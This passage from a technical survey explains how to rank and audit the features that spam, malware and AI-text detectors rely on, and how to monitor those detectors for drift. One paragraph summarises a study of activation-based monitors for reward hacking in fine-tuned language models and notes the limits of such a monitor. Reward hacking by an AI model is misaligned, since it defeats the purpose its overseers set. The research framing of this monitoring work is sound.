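Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used surrogates without elimination to study malware classifiers. They focused on packing, which compresses or encrypts a program. Malware authors pack files to hide their contents, but legitimate developers also do it to protect their code. Mohammed and Zhang trained a neural network on up to 56,526 features of Windows programs, then used a tool called TRUSTEE to fit a decision tree to the network's decisions. Because surrogate trees can change with the sample, they repeated the training and tree-fitting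 on samples with little overlap. An expert then inspected the top features in the files.

More than 85 per cent of those features were traces of packing, file metadata or short strings and had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Because Mohammed and Zhang trained a new network for every sample, this result describes what the training method does with such data. Showing what a particular scanner uses would require a surrogate of that scanner.

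### Repeating the training recipe

If the detector is small, the auditor can remove features and retrain it with the same data, preprocessing, settings and random seed. The auditor should first retrain it with all the features and confirm that its outputs match the original detector's, because otherwise every later comparison starts from a different model.

After the first removal, though, the ranking describes the training recipe rather than the original detector, because a retrained model can rely on "650" in place of "george". Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee comparable runs, since a random forest that considers a random subset of features at each split will draw different subsets once a feature is gone. Settings tuned for the full feature set may also work poorly on the smaller set, but retuning them would change the recipe.

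An audit of one detector can be a poor guide to another with a slightly different design, even when the two perform similarly on clean text. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares two detectors of machine-written Korean text. One combines the outputs of five sub-detectors, each trained on a separate group of linguistic features, and the other is a single classifier trained on all 47 features. Kim and Lee measured both by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. On clean text, the combined design scored 81.1 per cent and the single classifier 82.2. When they added typing errors to machine-written essays at a rate of 10 per cent, the combined design fell to 68.8 and the single classifier to 46.5.

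### An audit protocol

A ranking is only the beginning of an audit, because elimination always returns an order, even when the features are worthless. The following protocol tests whether the order means anything:

1. Set aside audit examples that play no part in the ranking.
2. Group correlated features, so that near-duplicates don't hide each other.
3. Rank the groups by masking, with a surrogate, or by repeating the recipe.
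4. Keep only the top groups and measure how well the detector still works. This tests whether they are sufficient.
5. Remove the top groups and keep everything else. This tests whether they are necessary.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random groups of the same total size.
7. Test the detector on data in which a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.
8. Plant a known shortcut in a copy of the training data, train a detector on it, and check that the audit finds the shortcut.
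9. Shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure, and check that it finds nothing.

Steps 4 and 5 can give different answers for the finished detector and for a retrained one, so the auditor should say which they tested. The spam filter labels 80 per cent of emails correctly. If the auditor masks "george", it labels only 70 per cent correctly, because it then has only "remove" to go on. If the auditor instead deletes "george" and retrains, accuracy stays at 80 per cent, so this mail can be filtered equally well without the word, even though the original filter depends on it.

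### Sufficient sets that are not necessary

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, ran both kinds of test on detectors of machine-written English. The detectors were probes, which are small classifiers trained on a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input). They used BERT, an older language model, without retraining it. BERT produced 9,216 activation coordinates per text, 768 from each of its 12 layers.

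For each of six text generators, one study trained a probe on 7,500 texts, half of them human-written, using a lasso-style penalty that sets most weights to zero. This is sparse feature selection during training, not RFE. The training was repeated 15 times on different splits, and a coordinate counted as stable if at least 12 runs selected it. Between 45 and 62 coordinates were stable, under 1 per cent of the total. Of the coordinates selected by either of two runs, about 70 per cent were selected by both, compared with a fraction of 1 per cent expected by chance.

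A second probe, with a penalty that spreads weight widely, used all 9,216 coordinates and was 90.5 to 98.8 per cent accurate. Probes restricted to the stable coordinates were 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accurate, though these figures may be slightly optimistic because pooling the 15 runs let every text influence which coordinates were selected. On text from generator families left out of the selection, the stable coordinates retained 86 to 94 per cent of the full probe's performance. This is stronger evidence that they carry a general signal.

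When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected coordinates with their averages, the full probe's accuracy hardly changed, so the information was also present in other coordinates. An auditor who tested only whether the selected coordinates were sufficient might have concluded that the detector depended on about 50 coordinates. Testing only whether they were necessary might have led the auditor to dismiss them.

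Blicharz and Grunwald also copied the selected coordinates from a machine-written text into a human-written one on the same kind of subject, which avoids the artificial values that averaging creates. The full probe then classified 1.1 to 8.2 per cent of the human texts as machine-written, depending on the generator. Copying random sets of coordinates of the same size changed the classification of 0.1 to 0.8 per cent. The selected coordinates were 10 to 16 times as effective as random ones. They call the selected coordinates sufficient to drive the probe's predictions.

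That claim is too strong for the full probe, which classified more than 90 per cent of the texts as before. The coordinates are enough for a new probe given nothing else, but the full probe spreads its weight over thousands of others, most of which still had the human text's values. Without the random sets, however, a change of 1 per cent would have looked like no effect.

### Removing a suspected shortcut

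A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons that won't hold elsewhere, like "george" in the spam data. To test whether a finished detector relies on one, the auditor selects or builds examples in which the shortcut is equally common in both classes, then measures how far accuracy falls.

In KatFish, an existing benchmark of Korean text, human and machine writing differ in length and comma use. Kim and Lee matched the two classes on both properties in the test data and compared the detectors' average AUROC before and after matching.

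| Detector | Original test data | Matched test data |
|---|---|---|
| KatFishNet, based on comma use | 80.6 | 67.7 |
| Kim and Lee's five sub-detectors | 84.1 | 78.2 |
| Binoculars, based on language-model probabilities | 76.0 | 72.2 |

KatFishNet lost the most, as expected if it relies on commas. But Binoculars, which has no comma features and needs no training on the benchmark, still lost almost 4 points. Matching can therefore make the remaining texts harder to classify for reasons unrelated to commas, and a detector like Binoculars helps to estimate how much. The matched sets were small, so Kim and Lee treat the figures as a trend.

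Mohammed and Zhang instead varied how well one shortcut, packing, predicted the label in the training data. Half of each training set was packed malware. The harmless half ranged across six mixtures, from entirely unpacked, where packing alone gives the right label every time, to entirely packed, where it gives no information. The top features were still mostly artifacts in all six. When packing no longer helped, the retrained classifiers apparently relied on other shortcuts, such as metadata left by the tools that built the program.

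The most direct test of a finished scanner is to give it unpacked malware and packed harmless programs. A scanner that had only learned to detect packing would get both wrong. The study's main dataset contained no unpacked malware, so it couldn't be used for this test.

### Planted shortcuts and shuffled labels

An audit that finds no shortcut may have missed one. To test how sensitive the audit is, the auditor can add a harmless marker, such as an unusual footer, to 90 per cent of the spam and 10 per cent of the legitimate mail in a copy of the training data. If the two classes are the same size, the marker has a correlation of 0.8 with the label.

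The auditor trains a detector on the altered data, then adds and removes the marker in test emails to check that the detector has learned the shortcut. A good audit should rank the marker near the top if it changes the detector's decisions, and low if it doesn't. Repeating the test with weaker markers shows how strong a shortcut must be before the audit detects it. Because the test uses a detector built for the purpose, it can't prove that the original detector is free of shortcuts.

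An auditor can test for false discoveries by shuffling the labels, as was done to expose selection bias in the gene data, and repeating every step, including the ranking. If the audit uses a surrogate, the auditor shuffles the detector's outputs instead. RFE will still rank some feature first, so the auditor needs to define in advance what counts as finding nothing. Held-out accuracy, or a surrogate's agreement with the detector, should be no better than chance, and the top features should differ from one shuffle to the next.

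A detector trained on shuffled labels may have memorised its examples. If so, it does rely on some features, and masking them will change its outputs. That change is evidence of reliance, but it would be wrong to conclude that the features predict the labels of new examples.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used shuffled targets to check a model that predicts how accurate a probe will be at each layer of a language model. The model's inputs were 35 measurements of the network of internal features that contributes to the probe's score. With the real accuracies as targets, the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.89. Across 200 shuffles, the correlation averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and none came near 0.89. However, 200 shuffles can't establish that the probability of getting such a high correlation by chance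 is below about 1 in 200.

There are further controls for probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label. A flexible probe may do well on both by memorising words, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the network represents. Nikankin and colleagues instead trained probes on a language model with random weights. These were less accurate than probes on the trained model but still better than chance, so part of a probe's accuracy can come from the input text rather than from anything the model has learned.

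### Elimination in malware and text detection

Malware researchers use RFE mainly to build detectors. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) converts program files into images and applies RFE in two stages. A random forest did best among the models that combined several kinds of image feature. It kept 83 features and classified 77.9 per cent of files correctly. *A Hybrid Approach For Malware Classification Using Secondary Features Fusion* (2026) wraps backward elimination around two kinds of tree-based classifier.

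*On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) ranks counts of processor events, such as memory reads, without RFE's loop. A neural network was 82.3 per cent accurate with 16 counters, 82.0 with 8, 79.0 with 4 and 76.6 with 2. These figures help an engineer decide how many counters to record, since a new detector with eight can be almost as accurate as one with 16. They don't identify which of the 16 the original detector relied on.

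Kim and Lee's study of Korean text comes closer to an audit because it measures what each part of a detector contributes. The detector has five sub-detectors, which cover word structure (morphology), sentence structure (syntax), sound and spelling (phonology), word choice (semantics), and politeness and discourse (pragmatics). They used greedy forward selection, adding the sub-detector that raised AUROC most at each step. Morphology was selected first for all three types of text. Every addition improved performance on student essays, but on abstracts of academic papers performance peaked at three sub-detectors and then declined.

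They also published the score for all 31 combinations, so a reader can carry out backward elimination by hand. The table uses averages over the three types of text and two tasks, detecting text that a language model wrote and detecting text that it edited.

| Sub-detector | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from all five | Rank by backward elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 77.8 | 8.1 | 1 |
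| Semantics | 65.6 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Pragmatics | 62.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Syntax | 61.1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Phonology | 60.5 | 0.9 | 4 |

Semantics is the second-best sub-detector alone, but elimination removes it first because the others already supply most of what it contributes. Forward selection on the same averages gives the same order as elimination, but only morphology's position is secure. Some of the choices between the others depend on differences of 0.1 points, far smaller than the variation between text generators.

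### Ranking the inputs of a probe

RFE can rank activation coordinates like any other features, since a linear probe has one weight for each. Researchers have mostly used simpler procedures. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) ranks coordinates once by their probe weights. It chooses how strongly to penalise the weights by comparing the probe's accuracy on only the top coordinates with its accuracy on only the bottom ones, masking the rest each time. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) retrains the probe on a growing set of top coordinates until it is nearly as accurate as the full probe. This tests whether the selected coordinates are sufficient but never updates the ranking, so it resembles the static elimination that did worse than RFE on groups of correlated features.

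*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) criticises rankings based on weights because correlation, differences in scale and the choice of penalty all affect them. It favours greedy forward selection based on held-out performance. Selecting 50 of 768 coordinates this way takes about 37,000 trained probes, while RFE could rank all 768 coordinates with 768 probes. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) avoids the repeated training by training a single probe that works for any subset of coordinates. Because this probe is trained on inputs with missing coordinates, masking coordinates no longer produces inputs unlike its training data.

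Ranking coordinates is worthwhile only if the activations contain information that an auditor could not get from the text. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for reasoning steps. They labelled steps as important or removable using the greedy procedure described above, then trained probes to predict the label from activations. The probes were at least 80 per cent accurate on balanced data. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed each step without the preceding text. Classifiers based on word counts or general-purpose text embeddings also did worse than the original probes, and a separate language model used as a judge was at most 60 per cent accurate.

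Surface properties such as a step's length, its position and the amount of arithmetic in it predicted importance better than chance, but much less well than the probe. This is good evidence that the probe does not rely on those properties alone. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high, though, because Nikankin and colleagues left out the steps removed late in the search, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. They also repeated the experiment with other labels, because the original labels came from the model's own gradients and might favour a probe on the same model.

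The origin of the labels is a bigger concern in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on a training objective while defeating its purpose, for example by exploiting a grader's weakness. Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They passed the models' activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compressed those features with principal component analysis and trained a logistic classifier on the result to tell which version of the model had produced the activations.

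The classifier could succeed by recognising any difference between the two sets of training data, such as topic or style. Its score rose as the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data increased from 5 to 90 per cent, but a style detector's score would rise too. Comparing the classifier's results with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers is more informative. On the versions trained only on reward hacking, the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.90 for Falcon, 0.96 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen. F1 also depends on how common hacking is. If 82 per cent of a model's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.90.

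Wilhelm and colleagues did not rank the autoencoder features, but an auditor could. If the columns of $P$ are the principal components and $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, the entries of $Pw$ are the classifier's weights on the standardised features. The auditor could rank features by these weights, mask the top ones, and test the monitor on a model fine-tuned on a third, harmless dataset. Alarms on that model would suggest that the monitor detects unfamiliar fine-tuning.

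### What a high rank leaves open

A high rank shows that a feature matters to a classifier, but not what the feature represents. This is easy to overlook when a feature's name is a readable word such as "george". The image-based malware detector kept features such as "hog_468", which measures edges in one part of a picture of a file, and an analyst can't tell from that feature's rank what the program does. Activation coordinates are identified only by number.

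The ranking also depends on the choice of axes. If a probe's signal lies halfway between two coordinates of equal variance, the probe gives both the same weight, so both look important. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the whole signal on one coordinate without changing the information or the probe's accuracy. A result such as "fifty important coordinates" therefore depends partly on the axes used to represent the network's activations.

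Sparse features are meant to provide more meaningful axes, but they can still be misinterpreted. Palit and colleagues studied a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces part of the network's computation with sparse features. For 100 prompts, they recorded which of 100 features were present and used ridge regression, without elimination, to predict the probe's margin from them. The margin is the distance between the probe's score and the decision threshold. The regression is a surrogate for the probe with more readable inputs. Predicted and actual margins had a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer and 0.86 at the best layer.

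To test whether such features mattered, Palit and colleagues disabled about 190 that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the model's next word. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. Disabling about 350 features that contributed only to the next word changed that word for every prompt, but the score fell only to 101.8. So the drop in the toxicity score didn't come just from damaging the network.

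Two features from the first layer dominated the regression. One responded to insults about intelligence, and the other, number 4345, to swear words and slurs. Palit and colleagues had trained the probe on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences about the same subject so that it would detect harmful intent instead of keywords. But the pairs differ in their offensive words, and the top features suggest that the probe relies heavily on those words. It might therefore miss a politely phrased threat or flag a quotation in a harassment report, and an auditor could test for both errors.

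Feature 4345 also had the largest weight in the regression for a sentiment probe. It was present in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so Palit and colleagues interpreted it as a marker of film-review style. The feature therefore has two descriptions, each based on the data in which it ranked highly, and neither accounts for both sets of examples.

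Looking only at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly makes such mistakes more likely. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) finds that these inputs are not enough to understand a neuron, and instead describes each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. It tests each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations. An auditor can test the label on a high-ranking feature the same way, by using it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new examples, including weak and unrelated ones, and checking the predictions.

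## Monitoring a detector with repeated rankings

An audit describes a detector at one moment. After deployment, spammers change their wording, companies change their phone numbers and engineers retrain the detector, so a ranking made at launch can go out of date. Repeating the ranking on each new window of data (a week or a month) shows which features have gained or lost importance.

### Why accuracy alone is a poor alarm

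Detecting a fall in accuracy, the obvious warning sign, requires labels, which often arrive late and sometimes change. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. Of the 21,359 apps from 2017 that were labeled malware, 1,108 now count as benign because the engines have changed their verdicts.

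The available labels may also leave out the malware that a detector misses, because analysts tend to check the files it flags, not the ones it lets through. If they track only false alarms, the detector can seem to improve while it misses more malware. Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM, a classifier made of decision trees, on apps from 2013 and 2014. On apps from 2018 to 2025, it wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of the benign ones, down from 2.7 per cent in the training years, but it missed 64 per cent of the malware, up from 1.7 per cent.

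A detector's accuracy can also stay the same while the inputs it relies on change. Suppose engineers retrain the first spam filter and its weight moves from "george" to "650". The new filter gives every email the same score as the old one, but it will fail if George changes his phone number.

A small fall in accuracy can hide a large change in the kinds of errors a classifier makes. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) altered the age and race values in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A random forest's accuracy for the protected group fell from 64 to 60 per cent, while its false positive rate for that group rose from 38 to 70 per cent.

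### Input drift, concept drift and retraining

The joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the labels $Y$ has two factors,

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X),$$

and either can change without the other. Input drift is a change in $P(X)$. Emails might get longer, for example, while an email with given features remains as likely to be spam as before. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Spammers might start to imitate personal mail, so that features which used to indicate a legitimate email no longer do. Usage varies, and *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) counts both as concept drift. Retraining changes the detector itself, which can happen without any drift because a new training run may distribute the weights differently.

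*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that tests on the inputs can't detect concept drift if $P(X)$ stays the same. These tests also flag harmless changes. Input drift can raise the error rate, and so set off error-based alarms, just by bringing in a larger share of difficult examples. In simulations for *What Changed?* (2026), every error-based alarm that the study could calibrate went off when the inputs drifted but their relation to the labels stayed the same. The usual response to an alarm is to retrain, which doesn't help if the new examples are just harder.

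### Two ways to repeat the ranking

A monitor can either run RFE from scratch on every window or keep the deployed detector frozen and score its features on each window, using masking, permutation importance or average absolute SHAP values.

| | Refitting RFE | Scoring the frozen detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks | Which features carry the signal now | Which features this detector relies on now |
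| Data per window | Enough labelled examples to train on | Unlabelled examples, or labelled ones to measure error |
| Training runs for 57 features | 57 | None |
| Cannot show | What the deployed detector uses | Concept drift, unless labels are available |

The labels for refitting should come from a random sample of all inputs. If analysts label only the emails the filter flagged, RFE will rank features by how well they separate correct alarms from false ones.

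A short window gives unstable rankings, while a long one mixes old data with new and reacts slowly. *Fast & Furious* (2022) illustrates the risk of never discarding old training data. Each month, it retrained an Android malware classifier and rebuilt the classifier's features using all the apps released up to then. On one dataset, the share of malware caught still fell from almost 70 per cent in January 2017 to under 5 per cent in March 2019.

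Running both designs helps identify the cause of a change. If the refitted ranking changes but the frozen detector's reliance doesn't, concept drift is likely. In the twin data, for example, two features are correlated at 0.9 and four are independent. Suppose each twin's covariance with the outcome falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while the inputs and the outcome's variance stay the same. Removing both twins and retraining then increases error by 0.263 instead of 0.516, which is less than the 0.36 for an independent feature, and RFE ranks the twins fifth and sixth instead of first and sixth.

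The frozen detector still gives each twin a weight of 0.368, so its average SHAP values don't change, even though its mean squared error rises from 0.044 to 0.339. Retraining would lower the error only to 0.297, because most of the lost information is no longer in the data. With labels, permutation importance would show the change, since each twin's score falls from 0.27 to 0.12.

If the frozen detector's reliance changes but the refitted ranking doesn't, the cause is probably in the inputs. Suppose a software update multiplies every link count by ten. The frozen filter's scores now depend mostly on links, but RFE standardises the features in each window, so its ranking stays the same. The team should fix the data feed instead of retraining.

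If both change, the detector's inputs may be coming from a new population, such as mail from a different country. If neither changes, the detector may still have become less accurate, because a ranking records only the order of the features. If every feature's covariance with the outcome halved, RFE would produce the same order. Monitoring should therefore record the scores as well as the ranks.

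After retraining, the team should score the old and new detectors on the same window, so that any difference comes from the detectors and not from the data.

### Building the alarm

Rankings vary between samples even without drift, so an alarm needs an estimate of the normal variation:

1. Choose a reference period in which the detector worked well. Group the correlated features and compute a reference ranking from half of this period.
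2. Draw many samples from the other half, each as large as a monitoring window. Rank the features in every sample and measure how well each ranking agrees with the reference.
3. Set a threshold near the low end of these agreement values.
4. Rank each new window in the same way, and raise an alarm if its agreement with the reference falls below the threshold.
5. Lower the threshold to allow for the number of windows.

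The halves need to be separate because samples that overlap with the reference data would agree with it too well. Each sample needs to be as large as a window because smaller samples give noisier rankings. Sampling whole days instead of single emails preserves ordinary variation, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Spearman's rank correlation or Kuncheva's index can measure how well the rankings agree. Comparing each window only with the previous one would miss a slow, steady change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a stability score for network-traffic features that combines the change at each step with the total change since the start.

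Commercial software may use a fixed threshold instead. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes an alarm for frozen models that starts from each feature's attribution in the training data, $a(f)$. It lists the features in the order of their attributions in live data, $f'_1, f'_2, \ldots$, and computes

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{a(f'_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Dividing this by the same sum in the training order gives a score of 1 if the order hasn't changed. The software raises an alert if the score is below 0.90. In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for test score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The live data reverses this order, and the score falls to 0.69.

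If the features are similarly important, the score may never fall to the threshold. Suppose the twins count as one group and $a(f)$ is the refit cost. If the twins drop from first to last of five groups, the score is still 0.92, the lowest value any order of these groups can produce. A threshold based on resampling would adapt to the data.

Repeated testing makes false alarms likely. If a normal window has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, a year of weekly windows will produce 2.6 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 93 per cent if the windows are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the 52 tests, which lowers each normal window's chance of a false alarm to about 0.1 per cent.

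Estimating such a rare event takes thousands of samples. With the 57 features of Spambase, ranking 5,000 samples by RFE would take 285,000 training runs. A rule that takes less computation sets the threshold at 3 per cent and raises the alarm only when two consecutive windows cross it. The chance of this in any two independent windows is also about 0.1 per cent, but the alarm comes one window later.

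Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms from drift tests on inputs over 30 simulated days without drift. One test, the population stability index, divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference data. With its usual fixed threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 examples, but on an average of 1.6 days when each had 200. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from other tests, but the counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without it.

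### False alarms from swapped twins

Ranking correlated features separately can make the alarm useless. Suppose the first-ranked twin in the twin data picks up random noise equal to 1 per cent of its variance. The variance explained by the full model falls by only 0.0013, out of a total outcome variance of 2. But the noisier twin now has a slightly smaller weight, so RFE removes it first, and the twins swap first and sixth place.

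This harmless swap lowers the rank correlation with the reference from 1 to −0.43 if the independent features keep their order. The real, harmful change, in which both twins lose much of their value, lowers it less, to 0.43 or 0.14 depending on which twin comes last.

Resampling the reference period would prevent the false alarm but hide the real change. The twin features swap places in about half of the samples, and the independent features are also ranked in random order because they are equally useful. Some samples exactly reverse the reference ranking. The normal range therefore runs from −1 to 1, and no new window can fall outside it.

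Ranking the twins as one group solves both problems. The pair stays first after the trace of noise and drops to last of five after the real change. Even if the independent features appear in random order, the rank correlation is between 0 and 1 in normal windows and between −1 and 0 after the real change. The pair's refit cost gives an even clearer signal because it falls by almost half.

The groups need checking too, because correlations can drift. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) argues that a feature's own distribution isn't enough to determine whether it has drifted, and also considers how the feature relates to the others.

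### Attribution alarms compared with input tests

Studies of frozen models disagree about how well attributions reveal drift. In *Explanation Shift* (2023), Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish the SHAP values of held-out data from those of new data. If the second classifier does no better than chance, the frozen model appears to be using its inputs as before.

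In one simulation, the outcome depended on the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on the two features found no significant change, while tests on their SHAP values found a very clear one. In another simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature unrelated to the outcome. The test on the inputs detected the shift, but the SHAP values and predictions didn't change significantly. A test on all the inputs together can also detect the change in correlation, so the main advantage of SHAP values is that they are unaffected by drift in features the model doesn't use.

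Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from elsewhere in the United States. The SHAP values changed most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. They resampled the California data 1,000 times to estimate normal variation. A change in SHAP values doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, and they acknowledge that their method can't detect concept drift.

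Zafar and colleagues are more sceptical of attributions. They added noise to test data and compared the features' rankings by average absolute SHAP value before and after. The table shows results from a survey of consumer spending. XGBoost is a classifier made of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

| Classifier | Added noise | AUROC before | AUROC after | Top-three features in the same position |
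|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Gaussian | 87.0 | 87.0 | 3 |
| Random forest | Uniform | 87.0 | 86.6 | 1 |
| XGBoost | Uniform | 85.4 | 79.5 | 3 |

An alarm based on the top three features would have gone off for the random forest that lost almost no performance, but not for the XGBoost model that lost 6 points. A longer list would have helped, since only half of XGBoost's top ten features kept their positions. Comparing the full distributions of SHAP values, as Mougan and colleagues did, might also have helped, because ranking features by their average values discards most of the information.

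The input test, a classifier trained to distinguish new data from reference data, had the opposite problem. It detected the Gaussian noise even though the random forest's performance hadn't changed. This is a false alarm for a team that wants to catch falling performance, although Zafar and colleagues count it as a success. Their combined system raises an alert if any of its signals changes enough, and it raised one in all 22 tests, including one in which the AUROC stayed at 75.7. They acknowledge that the risk of false alarms needs further testing.

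They also fitted a surrogate decision tree to each model before and after adding noise, and recommend these trees as a more sensitive signal. For the random forest with Gaussian noise, the two trees shared only two of their top five features, although the forest performed as well as before. Surrogate trees fitted to different samples can differ that much even without drift, so such a difference is hard to interpret without resampling the original data.

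The noise in most of these tests was artificial. In the one test with natural drift, Zafar and colleagues trained on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest's AUROC fell by 1.4 points and its top three features kept their order. XGBoost lost 2.7 points and only one of its top three kept its position, so in this test the ranking did change with the larger loss.

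### Malware and intrusion detectors over the years

Attackers have a reason to change whichever features give them away, so the useful features should change faster in security than in most fields. Haque and colleagues measured this change for a neural network that detects Android malware. Every month, they computed SHAP values for 100 apps and compared the top 100 features with the previous month's. Consecutive lists typically shared only about 18 features, while two lists of 100 drawn at random from the 4,561 available features would share about two.

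Some of this turnover may come from the small samples, and comparing two samples from the same month would show how much. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same procedure gave more stable lists on an older malware dataset.

*Fast & Furious* provides indirect evidence that useful features change. It compares updating the existing classifier after each drift alarm with rebuilding both the classifier and its features, which came from the most common words in the apps' code and settings. Rebuilding gave a higher F1 score in 10 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was from 65.9 to 75.1, but part of that gain may come from training the classifier from scratch rather than from using new features.

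A team can also use this information before the detector fails. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) identifies the features that contribute most to a detector's decline and limits their weights in an SVM. Michel and colleagues select stable features before training an intrusion detector. In one scenario, their detector scored 0.60 at the end of the test on their own measure of how well detection lasts, compared with 0.38 for standard traffic features. Features describing groups of connected machines scored 0.52 without this selection, so selecting stable features accounts for only part of the gain.

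No published study appears to track RFE rankings throughout a detector's deployment. The closest example, *Online Feature Selection for Efficient Learning in Networked Systems* (2021), reselects features after a drift alarm, which goes off when the disagreement between the model and a surrogate changes. That system ranks features again in response to drift rather than to detect it, so whether changes in RFE's ranking would give an earlier warning than other alarms remains untested.
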